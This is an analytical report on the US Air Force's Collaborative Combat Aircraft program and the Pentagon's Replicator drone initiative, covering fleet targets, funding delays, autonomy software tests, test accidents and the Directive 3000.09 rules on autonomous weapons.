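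But Congress had not approved any of this when the fiscal year began in October, and instead passed a continuing resolution lasting until December 11. MeriTalk reported in *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* that Meink complained such stopgaps discourage companies from investing and make it harder to raise output. Replicator had lost its second-year money in much the same way.

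The companies have gone ahead anyway. Anduril's new factory in Ohio finished its first YFQ-44A on July 27, and in September the Air Force took delivery of a new FQ-42 at Creech. But at the end of November General Atomics was still building the aircraft "on company investment as the government's funding plans mature", according to *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026). The phrasing is partly advertising, because the company wants to look like a partner that takes risks for its customer, but it suggests that a production contract did not yet mean full government funding for production. A large, established contractor can cover that cost for some months, perhaps a year, but is unlikely to build a fleet that way.

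### Targets and aircraft

Officials have given several numbers for the fleet since 2023. They are easy to confuse, partly because each one counts something slightly different.

| When stated | Target | Date for reaching it | What officials said they would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1,000 | None | A planning assumption |
| April 2024 | Over 100 | 2029 | Aircraft "on order or delivered" |
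| April 2026 | More than 150 | Before fiscal year 2031, which starts in October 2030 | Aircraft acquired |
| June 2026 | Over 150 | End of the decade | Aircraft procured |
| June 2026 | About 1,000 | None | Aircraft fielded |
| September 2026 | At least 500 | 2032 | Aircraft in service |

The target of 100 was easy, since aircraft on order would count even if no factory had started building them. "Procured" is also looser than "in service", because the Air Force could buy the 150th jet in 2030 and receive it a year or two later. Only the figure of 500 that Meink announced on September 14, 2026 clearly requires finished aircraft that units can use.

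The target of at least 500 CCAs by 2032 is also by far the most ambitious. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, calls it a step up from the Air Force's recent plans. If the service has 150 aircraft by October 2030 and "by 2032" means the end of that year, it would need another 350 in 27 months, or about 155 a year. The 2027 budget request covers 108 new aircraft, excluding CCAs, B-21 bombers and some small hand-launched drones. The Air Force would have to buy more CCAs in each of those years than it plans to buy of nearly all its other aircraft combined in 2027. CCAs are simpler and cheaper than fighters, so this is not impossible, but it depends on factories that made their first aircraft in 2026 and on money that Congress has not yet approved.

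Far fewer aircraft exist, and the Air Force has not given a total. The table gives the best estimate for each stage at the start of December 2026.

| Stage | Aircraft | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | At least 500 by 2032, about 1,000 eventually | Air Force statements |
| Contracted | Unknown | The Air Force withheld the quantities |
| Built | At least six, including the one that crashed | A minimum from press reports |
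| Fielded | None known | Only test teams and the experimental unit are known to have the jets |

The minimum of six aircraft is a sum from several reports. General Atomics had built at least three YFQ-42As by the time of the crash, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *ABD'nin harp uçağı elinde patladı! Hava savaşında dengeleri değiştirecekti*. The FQ-42 that went to Creech in September is a fourth if it was built after those three. Anduril had at least two, the prototype that flew in October 2025 and the first jet from Ohio. The true number is probably well above six, because Meink said in September that aircraft were already coming off both production lines.

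The zero in the last row depends on excluding the experimental unit. It is a military unit that has the aircraft and flies them, but it exists to run tests and experiments, which do not count as fielding. The Air Force has chosen Beale Air Force Base in California to host the first regular aircraft. Fielded aircraft may be harder to count once these arrive, because the service plans to do most of the training in simulators and to keep some of the jets in crates until it needs them, possibly at bases overseas. A crated jet that a trained crew could assemble and fly would reasonably count as fielded, but outsiders would find it hard to tell it from one with no crew ready to use it.

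### Increment 2 and the argument over cheaper aircraft

The Air Force buys CCAs in batches called increments, so that it can apply what it learns from each one to the next. The Anduril and General Atomics jets are Increment 1. The service first imagined Increment 2 as an "exquisite" aircraft, stealthier and more capable than Increment 1. Officials began to reconsider after the service's wargames suggested that large numbers of simpler aircraft would be more useful in a Pacific war, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*.

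Meink favored cheaper aircraft, saying in September 2025 that he would like Increment 2 to cost "maybe half" as much as Increment 1. Industry officials told Tirpak that at that price the Air Force would get something closer to a reusable cruise missile than a stealthy robot wingman. One of them, discussing Lockheed Martin's stealthy Vectis design, called cheap jets that could not survive "expensive cannon fodder" and argued that air defenses around the world would soon shoot down any CCA without a certain amount of stealth.

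Lockheed has an obvious interest in this argument, but its objection is serious. Company sources said that the Air Force had found its Increment 1 proposal too sophisticated and expensive, and Vectis grew out of that proposal. The value of a cheap jet depends on what it achieves before it is lost. If it fires its missiles, or if the enemy uses up a costly interceptor on it, losing it may be a good trade. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, made a version of this case in 2023, when he spoke of creating "so many targets" that an opponent would have to decide which ones deserved a missile. But if enemy defenses can cheaply destroy the jet before it comes within range of any target, buying twice as many would mostly double the losses. Which outcome is more likely depends on the range of the jet's weapons, the defenses it faces and how well it works with crewed fighters,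 and public wargame results are too limited to settle the question.

By late 2026 the Air Force had not publicly settled its plans for Increment 2. It gave preliminary contracts to nine unnamed companies in late 2025, but General White said in March 2026 that the service might instead expand Increment 1, partly to avoid a production gap between the two. Meink said in September that the eventual fleet could include several versions. Some companies are building aircraft before they have a customer. Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue, which the company hopes to sell as a future CCA, had flown by early October 2026 (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*). Lockheed expects to fly Vectis in 2027.

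Part of the demand for a cheaper aircraft may also have moved to another program. Alongside the 500 CCAs, Meink announced 500 Massed Modular Aircraft by 2032, drones that will succeed the MQ-9 Reaper in reconnaissance and strike missions. AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* reports his estimate that one would cost about half as much as a CCA, the same ratio he had wanted for Increment 2. If these drones meet the need for a cheaper aircraft, he may be freer to make Increment 2 more capable. However, no official seems to have said so, and the drones will not be built to fight other aircraft as CCAs are.

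The Air Force took 26 months to go from choosing two companies for Increment 1 to signing production contracts. If it chose Increment 2 designs in mid-2027 and moved at the same speed, it would sign production contracts in the second half of 2029. That would leave about three years to build those aircraft before the 2032 target, so the delay probably means most of the 500 would have to be the jets already in production.

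### Other services and other countries

The Navy and Marine Corps appear to be well behind the Air Force. The House Armed Services Committee expected the Navy to want such aircraft too, and its report on the 2025 defense authorization bill asked how the Air Force and the Navy planned to write shared open standards into their CCA requirements. The Marine Corps has been experimenting with the XQ-58A, an earlier uncrewed jet, since 2023. GAO's July 2026 assessment has a separate entry for the Navy's MQ-25, a carrier-based uncrewed tanker that will refuel fighters, but none for a Navy or Marine Corps wingman. This is only weak evidence that their efforts are small, because the assessment has no separate entry for the Air Force's CCA either.

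Other countries offer a better check on whether the American pace is exceptional. Turkey and Australia both fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets before the United States did. A Turkish Kizilelma launched one in late November 2025, and on December 9 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with Australia, destroyed a real target drone with an AIM-120. The American shot in July 2026 came third, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, and its target was digital. The Australian test, seven months earlier, was more demanding in that respect.

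The American jets started later but went from first flight to missile shot faster. The MQ-28 first flew in February 2021 and took almost five years, and the Kizilelma first flew in December 2022 and took almost three. Anduril's jet took less than nine months and General Atomics' about fifteen. Some of the difference must come from their easier test, and some from the two American companies' earlier work on uncrewed jets. It is reasonable to conclude that several countries can now build an uncrewed jet that fires a missile on command, and that the United States is unusual mainly in how many it intends to buy.

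In April 2026 the Netherlands agreed with the US Air Force to acquire prototype CCAs, becoming the program's first international partner, according to Aviation A2Z (2026). General Atomics plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany. Foreign orders could help keep production lines busy if American funding comes late, though a few Dutch prototypes would add little to the number built.

### Early dates and a distant fleet

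So far the CCA program has kept to its schedule much better than Replicator did. The production decision came early, airmen began experimenting with the jets by the summer of 2026 as the Air Force had promised, and the second missile shot took place in the season the service had named. The only clear delay was in Anduril's first flight, which was a month or two late. But Replicator had delivered hundreds of machines to regular units by the summer of 2025, while the CCA program has no known aircraft in an operational squadron more than two years after choosing its companies.

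The difference comes largely from the kind of promise each program made. One working aircraft is enough for a first flight or a missile shot, and the Air Force and its contractors control most of what those events require. Hicks's promise also depended on Congress and on how fast factories could expand. Replicator would have looked successful too if judged by similar milestones in the spring of 2024, shortly before its first deliveries.

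The CCA program will have to pass the same funding and manufacturing tests later. GAO has found that fast starts often don't lead to fast fielding. Of 40 programs that used the Pentagon's rapid-acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and some of the programs GAO reviewed are ending without a capability that units can use. Both CCA airframes look more mature, since they have flown for over a year and fired missiles. The software is harder to judge, and the Air Force will build jets for about a year before it picks the main supplier of their mission autonomy.

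Officials are also less accountable for the larger numbers because the deadlines are likely to fall after they leave office. Kendall, who set the figure of 1,000 and the target of 100 by 2029, left in January 2025. Meink's 500 aircraft are due up to four years after the current administration's term ends in January 2029. Meink's successors could cut the number and call it a change of strategy, as they could with any long-term plan. The program could first clearly fall short in 2028, when Kendall expected CCAs to be ready for combat.

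## What the autonomy software did in tests

The CCA's readiness for combat in 2028 will depend at least as much on its software as on its airframe. The public record of how well the software works is lopsided for both programs. The Air Force and the companies announce successes, usually without the test conditions, while most accounts of failures come from anonymous sources in news reports.

### One order, five layers

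If an officer in the Pacific orders a drone to "search this area and report ships", several layers of software have to work before a useful report comes back.

Flight control keeps the aircraft steady as the wind changes and the engine burns fuel. On newer aircraft it also handles takeoff and landing. The YFQ-42A does both at the push of a button, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). Flight control works the same way whatever the aircraft has been ordered to do.

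Most drones navigate by satellite signals such as GPS, which are weak, so an enemy can drown them out or broadcast false ones. Without them, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its movements since the last reliable fix. The estimate becomes less accurate over time. Software can correct it by comparing camera or radar images with stored maps, but the open ocean has few landmarks. After some hours the drone might be miles off, search the wrong water and report ships in the wrong places.

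Target recognition software uses sensor data to identify an object as a ship, and perhaps what kind. It can miss a ship or mistake a trawler for a warship, and reducing one of these errors often increases the other. A few false alarms during a search only take up some of the officer's time, but if the order were to attack, a single one could kill a fishing crew.

Mission autonomy software plans a search by dividing the area into lanes, and it leaves a lane when something deserves a closer look. If the radio link fails, it follows the rule its operators set beforehand, such as finishing the search and reporting on the way home.

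Coordination software lets one person give the same order to many vehicles. If an officer has ten drones and four boats, the software divides the area among them, sends a boat to inspect what a drone has spotted, and reassigns the lanes of any drone that goes missing. It also has to work out when several reports describe the same ship. The officer can then look at a single map instead of fourteen video feeds. Because the vehicles must exchange data to coordinate, this is the software layer most exposed to jamming.

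Errors in the lower layers carry upward. Two drones with different navigation errors will report the same destroyer in two positions, and the officer's map will show two destroyers. An apparent coordination failure may therefore have started elsewhere, which makes it hard to assign blame from press accounts.

### The Replicator software contracts

When the Department of Defense announced Replicator's second tranche in November 2024, it wanted software that could coordinate "hundreds or thousands of unmanned assets" and keep working under jamming. Six days later, DIU named seven companies to build prototypes in two projects. Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT) covered the coordination layer. ORIENT covered the communications and control network that coordination depends on, as C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) explains.

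According to Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts* (2024), 132 companies submitted 165 proposals for ACT, and DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero. It chose Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat from 119 companies for ORIENT. DIU did not disclose what the contracts were worth or when the work was due.

L3Harris, a large defense electronics company, had the broadest published task, which was to build the operator's interface, develop collaborative autonomy and act as systems integrator, according to Army Technology's *US DIU awards software contracts for Replicator initiative*. The company described its prototype as a way to operate hundreds or even thousands of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at once (L3Harris (2024)). Anduril's task was to adapt its Lattice software to coordinate thousands of machines without communications or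 satellite navigation, as ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024) reports. Vehicles that lose communications can fall back on a plan they received before launch and share what they have found whenever a link returns, but their coordination weakens the longer they are cut off.

DIU signed these contracts about nine months before Replicator's deadline, after Hicks had approved both tranches of machines. The suppliers therefore had to connect vehicles that different companies had designed separately, and some of those vehicles needed extensive work before they could operate autonomously. Anduril, unusually, made several of the vehicles as well as part of the software meant to connect them with competitors' products.

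### What went wrong in the trials

The Wall Street Journal gave the first broad account of Replicator's technical problems on September 26, 2025 (date confirmed by DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks*, 2025). It reported that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers working together to find and possibly strike a target. In Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, Anduril's software connected drones from several manufacturers, but the drones sometimes had trouble coordinating and performing tasks once they were out of the operator's sight. The Journal did not report the number of drones, the type of tasks, or whether anyone jammed the links. The exercise may also have taken place before DIU awarded the ACT contracts, so it is weak evidence about what Anduril delivered under them.

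The best-documented failure happened in June 2025 near Port Hueneme, California. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces. Support vessels were towing several robot boats to sea to test autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. The boats were GARCs, small reconnaissance craft made by BlackSea Technologies, and their autonomy was supposed to stay off until they were well offshore. But one boat running the L3Harris software switched into autonomous mode while still on its tow rope. It sped up, slowed down and swerved in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. The robot boat then turned back toward him. Another captain put his vessel between them, and a third crew pulled the man out without serious injury. The episode lasted about three minutes.

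Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled the safety lock. The software was also set to keep the boat 80 meters from every other object, which was hardly possible under tow. Its attempts to keep that distance may have caused some of the erratic movement, although Manson writes that the reason the boat turned back is unclear. The operator's mistake triggered the accident, but the design made it worse because a single message could start the autonomy and the towboat captain had no way to stop it. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had shown it could control a mix of vehicles from different makers. The program added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

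In a separate Navy test, drone boats from BlackSea and another maker, Saronic, collided. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) lists both this collision and the capsizing. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters, in a story that Dawn carried, that both accidents involved software failures and human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software that outside companies had added. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

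Several things also went wrong at an August 2025 demonstration in California, part of which the general taking over Replicator attended. Participants told the Journal that a BlackSea boat's rudder failed and it drifted away, and that a possible launch-tube fault delayed an Anduril drone. Software on several boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. This is more worrying than the mechanical problems because it would make reports from a search for ships unreliable even if every boat went where it should.

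An Army intelligence center's analysis suggested that the Switchblade 600 would be vulnerable where an enemy jammed communications, and the drone had already struggled in Ukraine, according to the Journal. AeroVironment replied that it had since greatly improved the drone and that the new version coped much better with electronic warfare. People familiar with the matter said the Army declined to buy that version for Replicator because it would have caused delays. If so, the deadline led the Army to accept a drone it had reason to think would do worse in combat.

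People involved in Replicator defended the program. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, conceded that the Pentagon could have run it better and been clearer about its aims, but said "big picture, I don't think it was that bad". Some participants called the August event a success and described mishaps as a normal part of taking risks. That is reasonable for a trial, since one in which nothing fails was probably too easy, but it is less convincing when the failures come after the purchase. The Journal's sources said that DIU had not rigorously tested vehicles and software before buying them, and that the Navy had bought hundreds of GARCs without clearly understanding their limits. Repeatedly changing the boats' software then added cost and delay. DIU and the Navy did not respond to the newspaper, and Hicks wrote that Replicator was on track when she left.

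The sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted Replicator to look bad while control of it was changing hands. But their account fits Manson's. She writes that at the time of the June accident, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, or sending one to coordinate with other vehicles or carry out a specific attack plan.

### Software that can move between aircraft

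The CCA program was less likely to have this trouble, because the Air Force settled how software and aircraft would connect before it ordered either in quantity. Its government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines the interfaces between the two. The aircraft's maker supplies the flight software, and any supplier's mission autonomy must be able to connect to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. When an operator orders a takeoff, the mission autonomy passes the instruction across the interface to the flight software, which works the controls.

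A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the interfaces, some reference code and a kit for companies that write mission autonomy, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Anduril and General Atomics are responsible for making the two kinds of software work together on their jets. Because the two are separate, a supplier could change how a CCA searches for ships without having to show again that the jet is safe to fly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* gives another purpose, which is to avoid "vendor lock", or depending on one company for every future upgrade.

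How easily the software moves between aircraft is less certain. In Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the architecture's developers promise software swaps "in hours rather than months." Ben Bradley, a former Air Force pilot at the software company Shield AI, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that connecting its program, Hivemind, to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Both claims may be right if a swap takes hours only after weeks of preparation.

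In late February 2026, Anduril demonstrated that two companies' programs can run one jet. *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (ASDNews, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of scripted tasks. The jet then switched in flight to Anduril's own Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the landing. There is less evidence that one program can fly both CCAs. Bradley said that Shield AI had flown the General Atomics CCA in simulation, because the Air Force had no time to pair every program with every aircraft in real flights. Open Arsenal's summary, which credits both main programs with flying both the Anduril and General Atomics prototypes, therefore seems to overstate what happened.

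Even with a perfect interface, a program would not perform equally well on both jets. The two aircraft carry their missiles differently, so the best moment to turn, accelerate or fire may differ. Suppliers would need to tune and test their software for each jet, though this would probably take far less work than writing it from scratch.

### Dogfights and stand-ins

AI programs had flown fighters well before the first CCA existed. The best-known flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In September 2023, in a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, it flew one-on-one mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. DARPA did not disclose which side won. In May 2024 Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the jet himself (Harpley 2024, *Air Force Secretary Flies in an AI-Piloted F-16*).

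Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine by September 2026, and combat beyond visual range as the next step. A close dogfight is mostly a problem of maneuver. The AIM-120 missile that the CCAs carry can hit targets far out of sight, so the software has to work with uncertain radar tracks, share them with other aircraft, and judge when a missile is likely to hit. The X-62A tests are good evidence that software can handle a fighter safely at close quarters, but much weaker evidence that it can fight beyond visual range, which is a CCA's main job.

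The Air Force has tested longer-range combat at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida with two XQ-58s, which stand in for CCAs. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot there, described the work in Aerospace America (2026). The team began with basic navigation and safety checks. It then flew one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, using programs that ranged from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. Later, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with the two XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario. The main aim was to learn how much a pilot can handle while managing uncrewed teammates, and the team recommended how the cockpit should display the software's current and planned actions.

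The Navy ran a smaller test with two jet-powered target drones under Hivemind's control. A virtual F/A-18 directed them to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, according to NAVAIR (2026). Mixing real and simulated aircraft is cheap and safe and lets engineers repeat a situation exactly, but a simulated enemy can only do what its programmers anticipated.

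### What the CCAs did on their own

The CCA's first mission-autonomy flights, in February 2026, were modest. The YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a program from RTX's Collins Aerospace, and carried out commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours. General Atomics did not publish the commands. For the YFQ-44A, Shield AI listed only mid-mission updates and "initial operational behaviours", according to Joint Forces' *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, compared this stage to teaching a student pilot, with questions such as "Can you avoid other aircraft?"

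The July test added a missile shot. Anduril's Lattice received the target data, and a human operator then authorized the strike, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an investment article that relies partly on Air & Space Forces Magazine. The target was digital, so the shot did not test target recognition.

By October, an F-22 pilot was directing a YFQ-44A with general orders instead of steering it, and the jet's software turned those orders into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). It did not disclose which maneuvers or tasks the jet performed or whose software it used, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Shield AI later said that the software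 was Hivemind.

The most advanced test so far came within three weeks of that flight. Shield AI said that Hivemind had enabled several CCAs to fly in formation and carry out tactics together against enemy aircraft beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) calls it the first such flight by CCAs. It is the only public CCA test of coordination between uncrewed jets. Most of the important information about it comes from Shield AI, which is competing for the main software contract and might well have kept a failed attempt private.

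Together, these flights show that a CCA can take off, land, navigate, fly in formation and turn a broad order into a sequence of maneuvers. No CCA found and identified a real opponent by itself in these flights, which is an ability the search for ships would require.

### The competition for the main software contract

In June 2026 the Air Force created a six-year pool of six suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It gave immediate work to Anduril, Collins and Shield AI after judging whether they could meet its schedule and price. The three are to compete in two six-month rounds, after which the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. In late September, Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, said of the choice, "We are getting close," according to Shephard Media's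 *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. Since the first round would end around December, the decision might come early, or he might have meant the choice of who continues.

Anduril joined late, at least in public, since the Air Force had named only Collins and Shield AI in February. An Anduril executive hinted that the company had paid for Lattice's development itself. Anduril also builds one of the two jets, the FQ-44A, so if it won, it would supply both that jet's airframe and its software. The interface would still let the Air Force switch to another company's software later.

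The contract makes that threat fairly credible. The Air Force can buy licenses from any of the six companies at any time, and it will pay the full license fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets operators' needs. This gives suppliers a reason to listen to crews. But until there is a war, operators will mostly have to judge the software by what they see in exercises, so a program that behaves predictably in training may earn better reviews than one that would perform better in combat.

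Predictability does matter, though. Jensen wants to use a language model to question a CCA's software after a flight and explain why it acted as it did, much as pilots review a sortie together. The tool is still in development, and its explanations would need checking, because a fluent account written afterward may not match what caused the maneuver.

### Which layer holds the programs back

Coordination looks like the bottleneck in both programs, especially the connections between vehicles and between new software and old equipment. Project Kahuna's drones had trouble working together out of sight, and the Navy's boats suffered from poor communication between their own systems and software from outside companies. McMullen, whose team uses far better aircraft, said that writing the AI agents at Eglin was easier than integrating them with older hardware, data links and requirements written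 without autonomy in mind. Flight control works much better, although the YFQ-42A's crash in April shows that it can still fail on a new aircraft.

There are two reasons to doubt that coordination is weaker than target recognition. First, recognition may be just as weak, at least for the CCA, since published tests have mostly used digital or simulated targets that made it unnecessary. Second, coordination has improved. Several CCAs flew tactics together in autumn 2026, whereas Replicator's drones struggled with simpler tasks in 2024. But those CCAs probably all used one company's software and a common interface. Replicator needed thousands of air, sea and ground machines from many makers to cooperate, and nobody has publicly demonstrated anything near that.

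### From the test range to combat

The table covers the main tests from 2024 to 2026. Their organizers have not reported jamming radio links or satellite navigation in any of them.

| Test | Uncrewed vehicles | Opponents | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Kahuna, 2024 | Drones from several makers, number not published | Not published | Operator, with drones sometimes out of sight |
| Replicator boats, June 2025 | Several boats, number not published | None reported | Towboat crews, and an operator on the dock |
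| California demonstration, August 2025 | Several boats and at least one drone | Not published | Not published |
| Navy target drones, reported January 2026 | Two | Two simulated aircraft | Orders came from a virtual F/A-18 |
| XQ-58s with an F-15E and F-16, reported 2026 | Two | Live or simulated not published | Pilots managed the drones, which asked permission for simulated shots |
| YFQ-42A with Sidekick, February 2026 | One | None reported | Ground operator sent commands |
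| YFQ-44A with Hivemind and Lattice, February 2026 | One | None reported | Not published |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | One | Digital target | Operator authorized the shot |
| YFQ-44A with an F-22, October 2026 | One | Not published | F-22 pilot gave general orders |
| CCAs in formation, autumn 2026 | Several, number not published | Not published | Not published |

The flight control results should carry over to combat fairly well, because air behaves the same way in a war. The recognition results will carry over less well, since an enemy can use decoys and camouflage or hide among civilian ships. Coordination is likely to suffer most. A capable opponent would attack the communication links while destroying some of the vehicles, so the software would have to reorganize the group without knowing exactly which vehicles were left. The Switchblade is a rare case where a product can be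 compared with its record in war, and the weakness people raised was jamming.

Public tests may make the software look worse than it is. The Pentagon keeps many exercises secret, and suppliers can update their programs within weeks, so a trial from 2024 may be a poor guide to software in late 2026. AeroVironment improved the Switchblade through years of use in Ukraine, which suggests that suppliers can fix some problems quickly in combat if they have time to learn and the customer buys the newer version.

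The next major test of the CCA is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida that usually focuses on airborne networks and command systems. *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* (UA.News) reports that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew there from Nevada and will practice with crewed fighters in a larger operation. An officer of the experimental unit said in September that the CCAs had never done this "for real". Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes the exercise as a completely new chance to see how they work with crewed aircraft. With four jets, the exercise cannot show how software would manage hundreds. It could show whether the CCAs remain useful when their links degrade, if the organizers jam those links and publish the result.

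## What the machines were allowed to decide

What the Pentagon allowed the software to do depended mainly on Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in 2012, and Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the 2023 revision added nine pages, a flow chart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

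The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban machines that choose their own targets, though news reports often describe it as a ban. Some of these weapons need approval from senior officials, and others do not.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive applies only to armed systems, so it does not cover Replicator's Ghost-X and C-100 scouting drones, however autonomous they are, unless someone fits a weapon to them. It probably did not cover the robot boat that capsized its towboat in June 2025 either, since Replicator's creators were not yet willing to put live ammunition on such boats.

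For an armed system, the main question is who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon, whose operator selects them, needs no senior review as long as it has no mode in which its owners *intend* it to choose targets itself. A weapon with such a mode needs the review even if crews mostly select the targets themselves.

Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt. One defends bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks. Another defends deployed uncrewed vehicles. In both cases an operator must supervise, and the weapon may attack only objects such as missiles and drones, not people. The third uses non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. Replicator 2, which was meant to protect bases from small drones, fits the first exemption well. Its software could therefore choose targets with less scrutiny than software used to attack enemy forces.

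Every other autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the development review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the fielding review.

The Department of Defense lists what these officials must verify. Before development, they check that the design lets commanders exercise judgment over the use of force, keeps the weapon to the time and area its operators intended, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for results, including those from tests under realistic conditions with possible enemy interference. Engineers must have shown that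 they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail.

Replicator's unusual purchasing methods did not exempt it from the directive, which counts any delivery for operational use as fielding, even of a prototype. But only a weapon that the department both develops and fields needs both reviews. A loitering munition that a company had already finished might need only the fielding review, and by then the officials could reject the design but would have little chance to shape it.

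An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, target types, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. If a program can change its software within weeks, how often it needs a new review depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially".

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review, but the department must still test the weapon and check that it is legal. Hicks held this waiver power while she ran Replicator, and her co-chair, Admiral Grady, was one of the officials who would have had to approve any autonomous weapon. The two people pressing hardest for speed would therefore have had a large say in any exception, though there is no public evidence that Hicks waived anything.

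Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, but they must still go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. If the Army bought the older Switchblade, which needed no senior approval, despite doubts about how it coped with jamming, as the Wall Street Journal's sources claimed, that raises the question of how well the testing rule worked.

### What "human judgment" requires

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

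Human judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even if they don't control it manually. For example, an officer might send a radar-hunting drone over a stretch of coast for one hour after checking that only military radars operate there. The drone picks which radar to hit, and nobody approves the attack. The officer could still have met the standard by making the important choices before launch.

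The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input. Operators need training and controls that clearly show what the weapon is doing and how to switch it off. But the directive does not require anyone to be watching at the moment of attack, and it sets no minimum time for a decision. It aims to reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while the mission succeeds, not to eliminate them.

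### Revisions and reports to Congress

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it.

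In a letter to Hegseth, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials were already hurrying to meet the deadline.

By early November there was no public sign of a new version of the directive, so the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules for both programs. It was in force throughout Replicator 1's two years and when the Air Force signed the CCA production contracts. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing the changes, though it released the 2023 version in full.

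A dispute with AI companies earlier in 2026 suggests how much autonomy the department wants to be free to use. The Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the department took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, describes the department labeling AI firms as supply-chain risks. These events don't show that the Pentagon had a fully autonomous weapon ready, but "any lawful use" allows more than the directive, which is a policy the department can rewrite itself.

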